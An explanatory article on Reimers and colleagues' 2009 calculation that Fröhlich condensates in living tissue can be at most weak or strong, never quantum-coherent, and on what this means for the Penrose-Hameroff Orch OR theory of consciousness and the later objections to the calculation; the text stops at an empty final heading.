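# Reimers and colleagues' 2009 argument that Fröhlich condensation cannot support quantum consciousness

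## Fröhlich condensation and its role in Orch OR

Fröhlich condensation is an effect in which energy supplied to many vibrations gathers in one of them. In *Weak, strong, and coherent regimes of Fröhlich condensation* (2009), the chemist Jeffrey Reimers and his colleagues Laura McKemmish, Ross McKenzie, Alan Mark and Noel Hush argued that living tissue cannot sustain the quantum-coherent form of this effect. They concluded that orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory of consciousness by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, is untenable. Defenders of the theory answer that the calculation is flawed, or that Orch OR does not need coherent Fröhlich condensation.

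### Fröhlich's model

Herbert Fröhlich, a theoretical physicist at Liverpool who had worked on superconductivity, predicted the effect in 1968. He started from the electric field across a cell membrane. Fröhlich (1988) recalled that the voltage is only about 100 millivolts but falls across a layer about a millionth of a centimeter thick, producing a field of 100,000 volts per centimeter. He expected electrically charged parts of membranes and large molecules to vibrate there between 10¹¹ and 10¹² times a second. He also knew from superconductors, lasers and superfluids that order can consist of a fixed relation between the phases of distant oscillations, rather than a spatial arrangement, and he thought the order in living things might be of this kind.

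The model consists of a set of modes, a heat bath and an energy supply. A mode is a pattern in which coupled parts can vibrate together at a single frequency. Fröhlich's modes are polar, meaning that electric charge moves back and forth during the vibration. A mode of angular frequency $\omega$ gains or loses energy only in portions of $\hbar\omega$, called quanta, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The heat bath is the surrounding material of the cell, at a fixed temperature. The energy supply, which Fröhlich supposed might come from metabolism, adds quanta to the modes at a steady rate.

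The modes exchange energy with the bath in two ways. A mode can pass a single quantum to the bath or take one from it, which by itself would bring the mode to the bath's temperature. Or a quantum can disappear from one mode while another appears in a mode of different frequency, with the bath absorbing or providing the difference in energy. This exchange between modes leaves the total number of quanta in them unchanged. Gori, Franzosi and colleagues (2026), in *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics*, give Fröhlich's rate equation for mode $k$ as

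$$\frac{dn_k}{dt} = s_k - \varphi\left[n_k e^{\beta\hbar\omega_k} - (n_k+1)\right] - \chi\sum_{j\neq k}\left[n_k(1+n_j)e^{\beta\hbar\omega_k} - n_j(1+n_k)e^{\beta\hbar\omega_j}\right]$$

Here $n_k$ is the occupation of mode $k$, the average number of quanta in it, and $s_k$ is the rate at which the supply adds quanta. The constant $\varphi$ sets the strength of the one-quantum exchange with the bath, through which the mode loses its surplus energy, and $\chi$ sets the strength of the two-quantum exchange between mode $k$ and every other mode $j$. The factor $\beta$ is $1/k_BT$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of the bath. With the supply switched off, both brackets vanish when every mode has its thermal occupation, $1/(e^{\beta\hbar\omega_k}-1)$.

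The term with $\chi$ produces the condensation. When a low mode 1 and a high mode 2 hold equally many quanta, transfers from 2 to 1 outnumber transfers from 1 to 2 by the factor $e^{\beta\hbar(\omega_2-\omega_1)}$, because the bath absorbs energy more easily than it provides it. At room temperature, this advantage is only about 1.6 percent for two modes 0.1 terahertz (10¹¹ cycles per second) apart. But the net downward flow contains the product $n_1n_2$, so it grows as the modes fill, and a strong energy supply can make it large despite the slight bias.

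The steady state shows where the surplus ends up. Since the two-quantum exchange creates and destroys no quanta overall, everything the supply adds must leave through the $\varphi$ term, and that term grows only if the modes hold more quanta. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

$$n_k = \left[1+\frac{\varphi}{\chi}\,\frac{s_k}{S}\left(1-e^{-\beta\mu}\right)\right]\frac{1}{e^{\beta(\hbar\omega_k-\mu)}-1}$$

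where $S$ is the total supply rate and $\mu$ is a quantity that rises with $S$ but always stays below $\hbar\omega_1$, the energy of one quantum in the lowest mode. As $\mu$ approaches that limit, the denominator for the lowest mode approaches zero and $n_1$ grows without bound. The denominators for the higher modes do not, so their occupations level off. Beyond a certain rate of supply, nearly every additional quantum therefore accumulates in the lowest mode. If $\chi$ is zero, $\mu$ is zero too, and no amount of supply produces a condensate.

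With a finite number of modes, the change is gradual. Gori and colleagues describe numerical solutions of a classical version of the equation in which the change becomes steeper as the number of modes increases, much as it does near an ordinary phase transition.

### Condensates, lasers and quantum coherence

Fröhlich himself compared his effect to Bose-Einstein condensation, in which many atoms of a suitable gas, such as sodium, enter a single quantum state when the gas cools below a critical temperature. The average number of atoms in a state of energy $\epsilon_k$ is $1/(e^{\beta(\epsilon_k-\mu)}-1)$, and the lowest state fills without limit as $\mu$, called the chemical potential in the case of a gas, approaches that state's energy. Fröhlich's steady state has the same form. In *Frohlich68a*, a set of notes on the longer of the two 1968 papers, the physicist Laussy quotes Fröhlich as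 writing that the excess energy goes into one mode "exactly as in Bose condensation" once the supply exceeds a critical value. But a gas condenses by cooling until it settles into equilibrium, while Fröhlich's modes condense at a fixed temperature and only while energy keeps flowing through them.

That dependence on a supply of energy makes Fröhlich condensation more like a laser in some respects. Snoke (2012) compares lasers with pumped condensates in *Polariton Condensation and Lasing* and notes that a laser also needs pumping above a threshold. Light already present in a laser stimulates the emission of more light into the same mode, and the factor $(1+n_k)$ in Fröhlich's equation has a similar effect. But the new light in a laser also takes on the phase of the light that stimulated it, whereas Fröhlich's equation contains no phases.

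A quantum system with two distinguishable states, A and B, can also be in a superposition, $w|A\rangle + z|B\rangle$, where $w$ and $z$ are complex numbers whose squared magnitudes give the probabilities of finding A or B in a measurement. The phase between them determines how the two parts interfere when they recombine, and a superposition has quantum coherence as long as this phase relation is stable. A qubit is a two-state system of this kind that can store information. If the surroundings end up in state P when the system is in A and in state Q when it is in B, the combined state becomes $w|A\rangle|P\rangle + z|B\rangle|Q\rangle$. When P and Q are clearly distinct, no measurement on the system alone can reveal interference between A and B. This loss of observable interference is called decoherence. It leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged, so those probabilities cannot show whether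 it has occurred.

The average occupation $n_k$ also does not show whether a mode has a definite phase, since a state with a well-defined phase and a random mixture without one can both average a hundred quanta. A large occupation does not require pumping either, as Gori and colleagues estimate that an unpumped mode at 0.1 terahertz holds about 62 quanta at room temperature. They cite such numbers as a reason to treat the vibrations classically, and their classical equations still produce condensation. They call the condensed vibration coherent in the sense that the parts of a molecule move in step, which classical objects such as pendulums can also do. Fröhlich wrote of "long-range phase correlations" in his abstract, but his rate equation alone does not establish those either.

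Condensation and quantum coherence need not rise together, as Xu, Bagrov and colleagues (2024) showed with a small model in *Fröhlich versus Bose-Einstein Condensation in Pumped Bosonic Systems*. They compared three versions of the rate equation for three modes: Fröhlich's original, a semi-classical version that follows random jumps of quanta, and one they derived from quantum mechanics. They measured coherence separately, by adding up the magnitudes of the entries in the quantum description that record superposition. Under pumping, the semi-classical version condensed most strongly. The quantum version showed coherence, but its lowest mode gained only a modestly larger share of the quanta. The result is only weak evidence about cells, because a protein has far more than three modes and the pump in the quantum model was itself a coherent field. The 2009 paper relies on the same distinction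 between condensation and coherence. It reserves the name "coherent condensate" for a condensate whose energy is in a single quantum state, and separates it from weak and strong condensates.

### Orch OR in its authors' terms

Penrose's argument about the brain starts from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that people can nevertheless recognize such truths, so human understanding cannot consist in running an algorithm. Many philosophers and logicians reject this inference, often objecting that people would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which they may not. Penrose concluded from his argument that some physical process in the brain must be non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce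 it.

He looked for the process in a gap in quantum theory. The Schrödinger equation makes superpositions evolve smoothly and predictably, but a measurement yields just one of the alternatives, apparently at random, and the standard theory does not explain when or how the one gives way to the other. Penrose proposed that this collapse is a real event with a gravitational cause, which he called objective reduction. Two superposed arrangements of mass correspond to two slightly different curvatures of space-time, and he holds that such a combination is unstable. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, give its average lifetime as

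$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where $E_G$ is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. The more mass is displaced, the sooner the collapse. A single isolated electron might last thousands of years or more. A crystal ten micrometers across, superposed in two places about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, might last seconds or minutes.

Orch OR adds that a collapse of this kind is a moment of consciousness if the superposition is organized enough to carry information, and that the choice of outcome is non-computable rather than random. The second claim explains why decoherence is so damaging to the theory. If the surroundings become entangled with the superposition, their displaced mass can dominate $E_G$ and trigger the collapse early. The randomness of the surroundings then masks any non-computable influence on the outcome, so isolation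 is needed to prevent this as well as to prolong the quantum state. Hameroff and Penrose say that without isolation, the collapse would look just like the random collapse of textbook quantum mechanics.

Hameroff proposed microtubules as the biological site. These are hollow protein cylinders, 25 nanometers across, that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transport within them. Their walls are lattices of the protein tubulin. In the original version of the theory, each tubulin could take either of two shapes or a superposition of both, which made it a qubit. Hameroff and Penrose have since changed their account of the qubit. The superposed tubulins would carry out a quantum computation until they reached the threshold for collapse. Proteins attached to the microtubules would influence which outcomes were possible, and this is the "orchestration" in the theory's name.

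The collapse rule gives the number of tubulins that must be in superposition for collapse to occur in a given time $\tau$. Hameroff and Penrose chose 25 milliseconds for $\tau$, to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second, and assumed that each atomic nucleus in a superposed tubulin is displaced by about its own width. They treated the nuclei as carbon and put the energy for each at $Gm^2/a$, or about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $m$ the mass of the nucleus and $a$ its radius, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters. A lifetime of 25 milliseconds requires about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, which corresponds to about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has the mass of roughly 9,000 carbon nuclei, so this is a few times 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose, who rounded along the way, give 2 × 10¹⁰. A slower event of 500 milliseconds would need only about 10⁹.

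They compare this figure with the size of the cell assemblies that neuroscientists associate with conscious perception, about 10,000 to 100,000 neurons. At 10⁹ tubulins per neuron, with 0.1 percent of them in the quantum state, 20,000 neurons would suffice. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hameroff (1998), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, had also arrived at 20,000 neurons, but from 10⁷ tubulins per neuron and a share of 10 percent. The hundredfold increase in tubulins per neuron was offset by a hundredfold decrease in the share, which nobody had measured in either case.

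In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose also tentatively proposed an alternative in which conscious moments follow the slow beat between two much faster oscillations. Coherence might then have to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds, but the superposition would have to extend over about a billion neurons, one percent of the brain.

### Fröhlich pumping as protection

Hameroff used Fröhlich's idea before he had a quantum theory of consciousness. In the 1980s he and his colleagues modeled microtubules as classical computers in which each tubulin changes state in response to its neighbors, with Fröhlich's oscillations as the clock that kept the changes in step. Such a clock requires regular motion but no specifically quantum behavior. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’*, recalls meeting Fröhlich in Stuttgart in 1986 and persuading him that microtubules were a plausible place for the effect.

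Orch OR required much more of Fröhlich condensation. In their mid-1990s paper *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, Hameroff and Penrose credited Fröhlich with predicting quantum coherence in living cells and identified his pumped vibrations with Bose-Einstein condensates. They also acknowledged that the warm, wet brain poses a difficulty, because large quantum states usually need either extreme cold or, as in a laser, a supply of energy.

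Hameroff raised this difficulty again in 1998, and in his summary of the model that year, quantum superposition emerged among the tubulins in the manner Fröhlich described. In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose recalled the suggestion that Fröhlich resonance would help microtubule states avoid decoherence by pumping them in a "laser-like" way.

The pumping was never the only safeguard. They also proposed that:

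- layers of ordered water, extending about 3 nanometers from the microtubule, keep out thermal disturbance;
- a gel of the protein actin encases the microtubules during each quantum phase and dissolves again, perhaps 40 times a second, to let signals in and out;
- charged tails on the tubulins attract a thin shielding layer of ions;
- strong electric fields from mitochondria, the cell's energy producers, give further protection;
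- the quantum states originate in pockets inside tubulin that exclude water.

These barriers can at best slow the loss of existing coherence, whereas Fröhlich's pumping mechanism was also meant to bring many tubulins into a common state. Pumping a laser maintains a light wave with a steady phase. But even a perfectly laser-like vibration would not by itself be enough for quantum computation, which needs superpositions of different tubulin states to survive, with their phases intact, for as long as the computation runs.

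*The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, a conference abstract by critics of the theory, nonetheless described coherent motion from Fröhlich condensates as essential to Orch OR. Reimers told PhysOrg.com, in *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009), that the theory was comprehensive in its physics and biology but did not specify the atomic motions that would form the qubit. His group had planned to simulate those motions in full to give Orch OR a firmer chemical basis, not to refute it.

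## The 2009 argument: weak, strong and coherent condensates

Orch OR relied on Fröhlich's mechanism to bring many tubulins into a common quantum state, so Reimers and colleagues worked out what the mechanism can produce. They solved Fröhlich's rate equations over a range of conditions and classified the resulting condensates as weak, strong or coherent. The rate equations leave out quantum coherence, so they tested for it with the Wu-Austin Hamiltonian, a quantum energy function for the modes, the heat bath and the energy source. They then compared the energies and temperatures each kind of condensate needs with those in living tissue.

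### How far from equilibrium a condensate must be

Reimers and colleagues integrated the rate equations numerically in two versions, according to *Hamiltonian Model for Energy Condensation in Classical Systems* (Preto, Calandrini and colleagues, 2025). In the semiclassical version, a mode gains and loses whole quanta but has no phase. In the classical version, its energy can take any value. For given mode frequencies and bath temperature, the steady state depends on two ratios: $s/\varphi$, which compares the energy supply with the loss to the bath, and $\chi/\varphi$, which compares the exchange between modes with that loss.

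Reimers and his colleagues expressed the departure from equilibrium as the temperature of the modes, $T_S$, divided by the temperature of the bath, $T$. Salari, Tuszynski and colleagues (2010), in *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems*, who object to the definition, quote the relation as

$$\frac{T_S}{T}\approx 1+\frac{s}{\varphi}\,e^{-\hbar\omega_0/2k_BT}$$

where $\omega_0$ is a fixed frequency. For a frequency of 1 terahertz at body temperature, the exponential is about 0.93, so the ratio is close to $1+s/\varphi$.

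This follows from the rate equation, in which the loss through the $\varphi$ terms must balance the whole supply in the steady state. If the energy of one quantum is well below $k_BT$, this balance gives each mode an average energy of about $k_BT(1+s/\varphi)$, where $s$ is the average supply per mode. Undriven modes would have the same average energy in a bath at temperature $T_S$. The temperature ratio therefore measures the modes' average energy, while $\chi/\varphi$ governs how unevenly that energy is distributed among them.

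Reimers and colleagues gave two very different temperatures, a lower one for condensation to have any significant effect and a higher one for coherence. The lower figure appears in a later comment on Orch OR by the same five scientists, *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013). They recalled that even the classical effects of condensation became significant only when parts of the system were above 500 K and the surroundings were at room temperature. If those parts are the modes, the ratio $T_S/T$ is about 1.7, which requires a supply of roughly 0.7$\varphi$ per mode. The tissue as a whole would not have to be at 500 K, since a vibration can hold more energy than its surroundings would give it as long as something keeps replacing the energy it loses.

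*Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* gives temperatures of up to 100 million kelvin for coherent condensates, but no lower limit. At 100 million kelvin, the average energy per mode would be about 8,600 electronvolts, more than 2,000 times the energy of a typical carbon-carbon single bond, so no protein could survive.

Splitting one molecule of ATP, which powers most of the work in a cell, releases about half an electronvolt. Raising a mode from 300 K to 500 K takes less than a twentieth of that, although the cell would have to keep supplying energy as the mode lost it. Raising a mode to 100 million kelvin would take the energy from splitting about 17,000 ATP molecules, even without losses.

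### Three kinds of condensate and their signs

A weak condensate redistributes enough energy to alter chemical reaction rates. Molecules react when they have enough energy to cross a barrier, and extra energy in a vibration that carries them toward the barrier can speed up the reaction. Evidence for a weak condensate would be a larger change in the rate of a reaction, such as one controlled by an enzyme, than ordinary heating could explain.

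In a strong condensate, an extremely large amount of energy sits in one mode. In a spectrum, this lowest mode should stand out far above its neighbors. *Quantum fluctuations in Fröhlich condensate of molecular vibrations driven far from equilibrium* (2018) also connects condensation with a narrow spectral line. Such a line would show which mode holds the energy and how regular the vibration is, but a classical oscillator can also have a narrow line.

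A coherent condensate has its energy in a single quantum state. To identify one, an experiment would have to show a stable quantum phase relation, for example through interference. A faster reaction or a large peak would not be enough, because weak and strong condensates can produce those effects with incoherent vibrations.

In the abstract of *Weak, strong, and coherent regimes of Fröhlich condensation*, the group wrote that nobody had documented an unambiguous example of Fröhlich condensation in four decades of intense research. They thought its most likely signs were significant but far less exotic than the superconductor-like properties people usually had in mind, so earlier experimenters may have been looking for the wrong thing. Those experimenters had tried to make coherent condensates by channeling large amounts of mechanical energy into a particular mode, an approach that the 2009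 calculations imply can never work.

### The Wu-Austin test for coherence

Fröhlich wrote down his rate equations without deriving them from a microscopic model. Wu and Austin later supplied one, as *Out-of-equilibrium collective oscillation as phonon condensation in a model protein* (2017) recounts. In their model, the molecule's modes, the heat bath and the energy source are three sets of oscillators. In the classical version that Preto and colleagues use, the energy of the interactions between them has the form

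$$V=\sum_{i,k}\phi_{ik}\,x_i b_k+\sum_{i,l}\xi_{il}\,x_i r_l+\sum_{i,j,k}\lambda_{ijk}\,x_i x_j b_k$$

Here $x_i$ is the displacement of mode $i$, $b_k$ that of a bath oscillator and $r_l$ that of a source oscillator. The coefficients $\phi_{ik}$, $\xi_{il}$ and $\lambda_{ijk}$ set the coupling strengths. The first sum describes the exchange of single quanta between a mode and the bath, and the second describes the supply of energy from the source to the modes. The third sum couples two modes to one bath oscillator, which produces the energy exchange between modes that makes condensation possible.

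Physicists derive Fröhlich's rate equations from this model by treating the couplings as small, which makes each rate proportional to the square of a coupling coefficient. Preto (2012), in *Semi-classical statistical approach to Fröhlich condensation theory*, also had to assume decoherence to get from the quantum model to an equation for the probabilities of different numbers of quanta. A solution of the rate equations therefore cannot show quantum coherence, however strong the condensate. The Hamiltonian retains the phases, so the 2009 group needed it for this step.

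Reimers and colleagues found that the Wu-Austin Hamiltonian, which they regarded as the simplest description of condensates formed with mechanically supplied energy, does not produce coherent condensates. *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* reports their result more generally, as showing that no amount of mechanical energy can produce a coherent condensate.

The way energy enters the model helps to explain this. Preto treats the source as a second heat bath, which changes the occupation $n_k$ of a mode at the rate

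$$\varphi^s\left(n_k+1-n_k e^{\beta_s\hbar\omega_k}\right)$$

where $\varphi^s$ is the strength of the coupling to the source and $\beta_s$ is $1/k_BT$ at the source's temperature. If the source is infinitely hot, $\beta_s$ is zero and the expression reduces to the constant $\varphi^s$, which is exactly the steady supply that Fröhlich assumed. But a heat bath delivers its quanta at random, with no common phase. Making it hotter or coupling it more strongly adds more quanta without putting them in step. The exchange between modes cannot repair this, because it runs through bath oscillators that are themselves in random thermal motion.

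A steady electromagnetic wave has its own phase and can push a charged vibration in time with it, much as regular pushes keep a swing moving. Reimers and colleagues therefore considered terahertz radiation and microwave reactors, which chemists use to drive reactions, the most likely means of making coherent condensates. They still did not think such condensates could support quantum consciousness, because they judged the required energies unattainable in living tissue and the condensates too fragile.

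Reimers and colleagues' calculations and simulations put the lifetime of the coherence below one period of the vibration. At 1 terahertz, a period is a trillionth of a second, so the 25 milliseconds that Hameroff and Penrose chose for a conscious moment would span 25 billion periods. At 8 megahertz, a period lasts about 125 nanoseconds, and 25 milliseconds would still span some 200,000 periods. The limit is less decisive against Hameroff and Penrose's later alternative, in which coherence might need to last only 10 nanoseconds. That is less than one period at 8 megahertz, so the objection would have to rest on the energy requirement instead.

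The negative result is only as general as the Wu-Austin Hamiltonian, which has a known defect. *On the Theoretical Possibility of Quantum Visual Information Transfer* (2008) notes that this Hamiltonian has no finite ground state, so its energy has no lower limit. This is because its last sum contains a product of three displacements. When the displacements are large, this product can become negative faster than the ordinary energy of the oscillators increases, since that energy grows only as the square of the displacement. Preto and colleagues encountered a runaway of this kind when they used constant couplings, but their simulations behaved well when they scaled the couplings to the frequencies and masses of the oscillators.

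Physicists have continued to use the model despite this. *Full quantum theory of nonequilibrium phonon condensation and phase transition* (2022) derives a full quantum theory from it and proves that a true phase transition to the condensate occurs in a limiting case. According to the paper, little had been known about the condensate's quantum and statistical properties near the transition. The 2009 finding is therefore strong evidence about condensates fed by random energy, but weaker evidence about every possible way of driving a protein.

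### Thermal quanta at body temperature

A short calculation shows how much thermal noise any quantum state in these vibrations would have to contend with. The average number of quanta in an undriven mode of frequency $f$ is

$$n=\frac{1}{e^{hf/k_BT}-1}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. At 310 K, body temperature, the energy $k_BT$ equals that of one quantum at about 6.5 terahertz. For a mode at 1 terahertz, $hf/k_BT$ is 0.155, and $n$ is about 6.

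The second example is a resonance at 8.085 megahertz that Pokorný, who has studied Fröhlich's effect for decades, observed in microtubules. Reimers and colleagues named it as a possible weak condensate. For this mode, $hf/k_BT$ is only 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and $n$ is about 800,000. Both modes hold about $k_BT$ of energy, but the slower one has far smaller quanta, so its large $n$ does not mean it is especially energetic.

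The number of quanta also fluctuates widely around these averages. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(n+1)}$, which is about 6.5 for the terahertz mode and again about 800,000 for Pokorný's. A qubit made from the two lowest states of Pokorný's mode, with zero quanta and one quantum, would be unworkable under these conditions. The mode would almost never be in either state, and the bath would add and remove quanta roughly 800,000 times as fast as a mode with the same coupling would lose a single quantum at absolute zero. At 1 terahertz the noise is far smaller, but an undriven mode would still be in its lowest state only about one-seventh of the time.

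The formula applies to thermal equilibrium, however, so it cannot rule out order in a driven system. An FM radio transmitter works at around 100 megahertz, where a mode at 310 K holds about 65,000 thermal quanta. The transmitted wave still has a steady phase because the circuit adds far more quanta than that, and adds them in step. The thermal occupation sets the noise level that a coherent drive must overcome. Fröhlich's pumping does little to overcome it because it supplies quanta at random. Doubling the occupation of Pokorný's mode this way would bring it to 1.6 million quanta without making its phase any steadier.

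### Enzymes and the conclusion about Orch OR

The group still argued that weak condensates may have profound effects on chemical reactions and enzymes, which is close to a use Fröhlich himself had proposed. The energy to produce the condensates might come from the cell's own chemistry or from radio waves, microwaves or terahertz radiation. The group suggested that weak condensates could contribute to microwave chemistry and to medical uses of terahertz radiation.

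Later work gives this positive claim some support. *Terahertz radiation induces non-thermal structural changes associated with Fröhlich condensation* (2015) reported structural changes in a protein crystal under terahertz radiation beyond those caused by heat. Preto and colleagues cite experiments in which laser light produced sharp peaks below 1 terahertz in the spectra of bovine serum albumin, a blood protein, and R-phycoerythrin, a light-harvesting protein. Warming alone could also set off the low-frequency vibration in R-phycoerythrin. These results suggest that energy can gather in particular vibrations of a protein, but they do not establish a single quantum state, and they do not concern microtubules. *Quantum fluctuations in Fröhlich condensate of molecular vibrations driven far from equilibrium* proposes bovine serum albumin and the enzyme lysozyme as better candidates for observing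 a condensate than the lengthwise vibrations of microtubules.

Preto and colleagues also produced condensates in a simulation that used only classical mechanics. They coupled nine protein modes, between 0.2 and 1 terahertz, to a bath at 300 K and an energy source at 3,000 K. Enough energy gathered in the lowest mode that the result would count as a weak condensate by the index and threshold that Reimers and colleagues used. The condensates held energy equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 K, or about 2 to 20 kilocalories per mole, which is typical of the energy barriers that proteins cross when they change shape. Preto and colleagues concluded that the 2009 threshold for biological relevance could be lower.

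In the simulation, the condensate disappeared when the bath could also absorb the combined energy of two quanta, a process that destroys quanta instead of passing them down to the lowest mode. It is not yet known whether real proteins avoid this process. Even so, the simulation supports the 2009 group's view that condensation is a classical process, and a lower threshold for weak condensates would not make coherent condensates any easier to achieve.

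Reimers and colleagues argued that coherent Fröhlich condensates cannot form in a biological environment. In the abstract, they therefore declared untenable Orch OR and related theories "that embody coherent Fröhlich condensation as an essential element." This conclusion also assumes that Orch OR needs such condensates, but the calculations address only whether they can form in living tissue. The argument would not apply to a theory that obtained its coherence in some other way.

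Reimers made the same distinction in the 2009 interview. "Strictly, we show that Fröhlich condensation cannot cause quantum consciousness," he said, and the challenge was then to find another process that would guarantee the coherence. Quantum condensates of vibrations do exist in warm matter. *Out-of-equilibrium collective oscillation as phonon condensation in a model protein* cites observations of them at room temperature in layered solids, where scattering around defects synchronizes the vibrations, but these solids are a very different environment from a microtubule.

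Reimers doubted that a substitute would be found in biology. He pointed out that coherence in comparable systems, including photosynthesis, lasts only a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and that Orch OR needs coherence to last at least a million times longer. In their 2013 comment, Reimers and colleagues put the usual range for quantum processes involving electron motion at 0.01 to 30 picoseconds. Even 30 picoseconds is almost a billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

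## Whether the calculation is right

In 2010, Salari and colleagues argued that the 2009 calculation mishandles temperature. Their two objections concern extreme temperatures and do not change the result at 310 K. Later theorists found better reasons to question how much energy a strong condensate needs and how long its phase can last. But none derived the coherent condensate that the 2009 paper ruled out, and no laboratory has observed one.

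### Two objections about temperature

In Fröhlich's rate equation, the loss to the heat bath includes the exponential $e^{\hbar\omega/k_BT}$ multiplied by a coefficient, $\varphi$, that depends on the bath's temperature $T$. According to Salari and colleagues, Reimers and colleagues replaced $\varphi$ with a constant, its value at absolute zero. The exponential grows without limit as $T$ falls toward zero, so a constant $\varphi$ makes the loss infinite, which is unphysical.

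They are right about absolute zero. The correct temperature dependence follows from the derivation of the rate equations by Preto, which gives

$$\varphi(T)=\frac{\varphi_0}{e^{\hbar\omega/k_BT}-1}$$

where $\varphi_0$ is the rate at which the mode would lose each quantum at absolute zero. This coefficient shrinks as fast as the exponential grows, and the loss settles at $\varphi_0 n$.

The problem does not arise at 310 K. For a mode at 1 terahertz, the exponential is about 1.17, so $\varphi(T)$ has a definite value that can be used in the ratios $s/\varphi$ and $\chi/\varphi$. If the 2009 group did use the zero-temperature value, correcting it would make condensation harder. At 1 terahertz, $\varphi$ is about six times larger at 310 K than $\varphi_0$, so the supply would also have to be about six times larger to reach the same ratio. Salari and colleagues raise the same complaint about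 the exchange between modes. The same reply applies, since Preto's derivation gives that coefficient a similar thermal factor.

Their other objection concerns the 2009 relation for the temperature of the modes, $T_S/T\approx 1+(s/\varphi)\,e^{-\hbar\omega_0/2k_BT}$. They point out that $T$ appears on both sides and that the two sides seem to have different limits. They say that as $T$ goes to zero, $T_S/T$ becomes infinite while the right side becomes 1, and that as $T$ goes to infinity, $T_S/T$ becomes zero while the right side becomes $1+s/\varphi$.

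Both limits hold $T_S$ fixed while $T$ changes, but the relation determines $T_S$. For a given $s/\varphi$, the modes cool and warm with the bath. As the formula requires, $T_S/T$ tends to 1 as the bath cools and to $1+s/\varphi$ as it heats up. If $T_S$ stayed fixed while the bath kept getting hotter, the pumped modes would end up colder than their surroundings, which supplying energy cannot cause.

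The exponential in the relation is an approximation. It comes from setting the energy of a mode's thermal quanta to $k_BT\,e^{-\hbar\omega/2k_BT}$, which is close as long as one quantum carries less energy than $k_BT$. At 1 terahertz and 310 K, the error is about 0.1 percent. The approximation fails near absolute zero, where a pumped mode would keep some of its quanta however cold the bath became, but this doesn't matter for living tissue.

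Salari and colleagues also noticed that the 2009 paper cites references numbered up to 51 for its high-temperature limit, but its reference list ends at 49. This error makes the approximation harder to trace, but it doesn't make the approximation wrong.

They concluded that coherent Fröhlich states in microtubules remain hypothetically possible, but they did not calculate one or offer an alternative analysis of coherence in the Wu-Austin Hamiltonian. Later in 2010, Rahnama, Tuszynski and colleagues wrote in *Emission of Mitochondrial Biophotons and their Effect on Electrical Activity of Membrane* that the objections had shown "serious problems" in the 2009 calculation. They then assumed a coherent state in microtubules and modeled how light from mitochondria might switch it on and off. Their paper was not an independent check of the objections, because Rahnama, Tuszynski and Salari had also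 co-written the paper that raised them.

### Coupling strengths and "strong" condensates

Preto, Floriani and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Hamiltonian Dynamics of Fröhlich Condensates in Classical Systems* (2025), the first version of the paper on the nine-mode classical simulation. They pointed out that the 2009 group had explored the Wu-Austin Hamiltonian only with constant coupling coefficients. At a given temperature, a slow mode swings more widely than a fast one of the same mass. For example, a mode at 0.2 terahertz swings five times as widely as one at 1 terahertz. Each coefficient multiplies the displacements, so constant coefficients make the slow modes interact much more strongly. Preto and colleagues argued that using constant coefficients drastically limited which condensates the 2009 search could find.

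The simulation group used their own scaled couplings, under which all modes contributed equally, and obtained condensates they called strong. The lowest mode held about a dozen $k_BT$ with the bath at 300 K. They presented this as evidence against the 2009 group's view that strong condensates need too much energy to be likely in living tissue. But in the later revision they counted their condensates as weak by the 2009 index. The 2026 review by Gori and colleagues, which shares an author with the simulation paper, still lists strong condensation at room temperature among the results.

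The disagreement is therefore mostly about where "strong" begins. Only the bath was at room temperature. The energy source was at 3,000 K, and a classical mode with a dozen $k_BT$ has the average energy of one at 3,600 K. That is well above the 500 K at which the 2009 group expected significant effects, but nearly 30,000 times below the 100 million kelvin at the top of their range for coherent condensates. *Weak, strong, and coherent regimes of Fröhlich condensation* also calls only coherent condensates inaccessible in a biological environment in its abstract. The criticism of constant couplings is fair for strong condensates, but a classical simulation cannot test how different couplings would affect quantum coherence.

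Preto and colleagues also found that condensation depends on the form of the couplings, since it disappeared when they replaced the bath oscillator in the exchange between modes with a third protein mode. It still occurred when they changed the friction that held the bath and source at their temperatures by a factor of roughly thirty. It also occurred when they no longer required frequencies to match exactly, provided that slow bath oscillators dominated the exchange. With weaker couplings, the condensate was more pronounced but took much longer to form.

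They had chosen couplings that would produce a condensate within several hundred nanoseconds, because longer simulations take a lot of computing time. The couplings in real proteins are unknown, but researchers might be able to estimate them by simulating a protein's individual atoms. Two such studies, from 2023 and 2024, did not reproduce the vibrations that experimenters had reported in proteins. Preto and colleagues do not consider the studies a refutation, because the simulations covered at most a microsecond, while the experiments lasted 1 to 100 seconds.

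The Wu-Austin Hamiltonian has no lowest energy. In the main model of their review, Gori and colleagues fix this by adding a term that couples four modes at a time. They then make the quantum model classical by assuming that every mode is in a coherent state, the quantum state most like an ordinary vibration, and that no two modes are entangled.

In their numerical solutions, condensation begins when the supply is about ten times the loss coefficient, which corresponds to an average energy of roughly 11 $k_BT$ per mode. As the supply increases further, nearly all the energy ends up in the lowest mode. These solutions could describe a weak condensate or, with enough energy, a strong one, but they are not evidence of a coherent condensate, because the derivation assigns each mode a phase from the start instead of showing that the pumping would produce one.

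### What quantum models add

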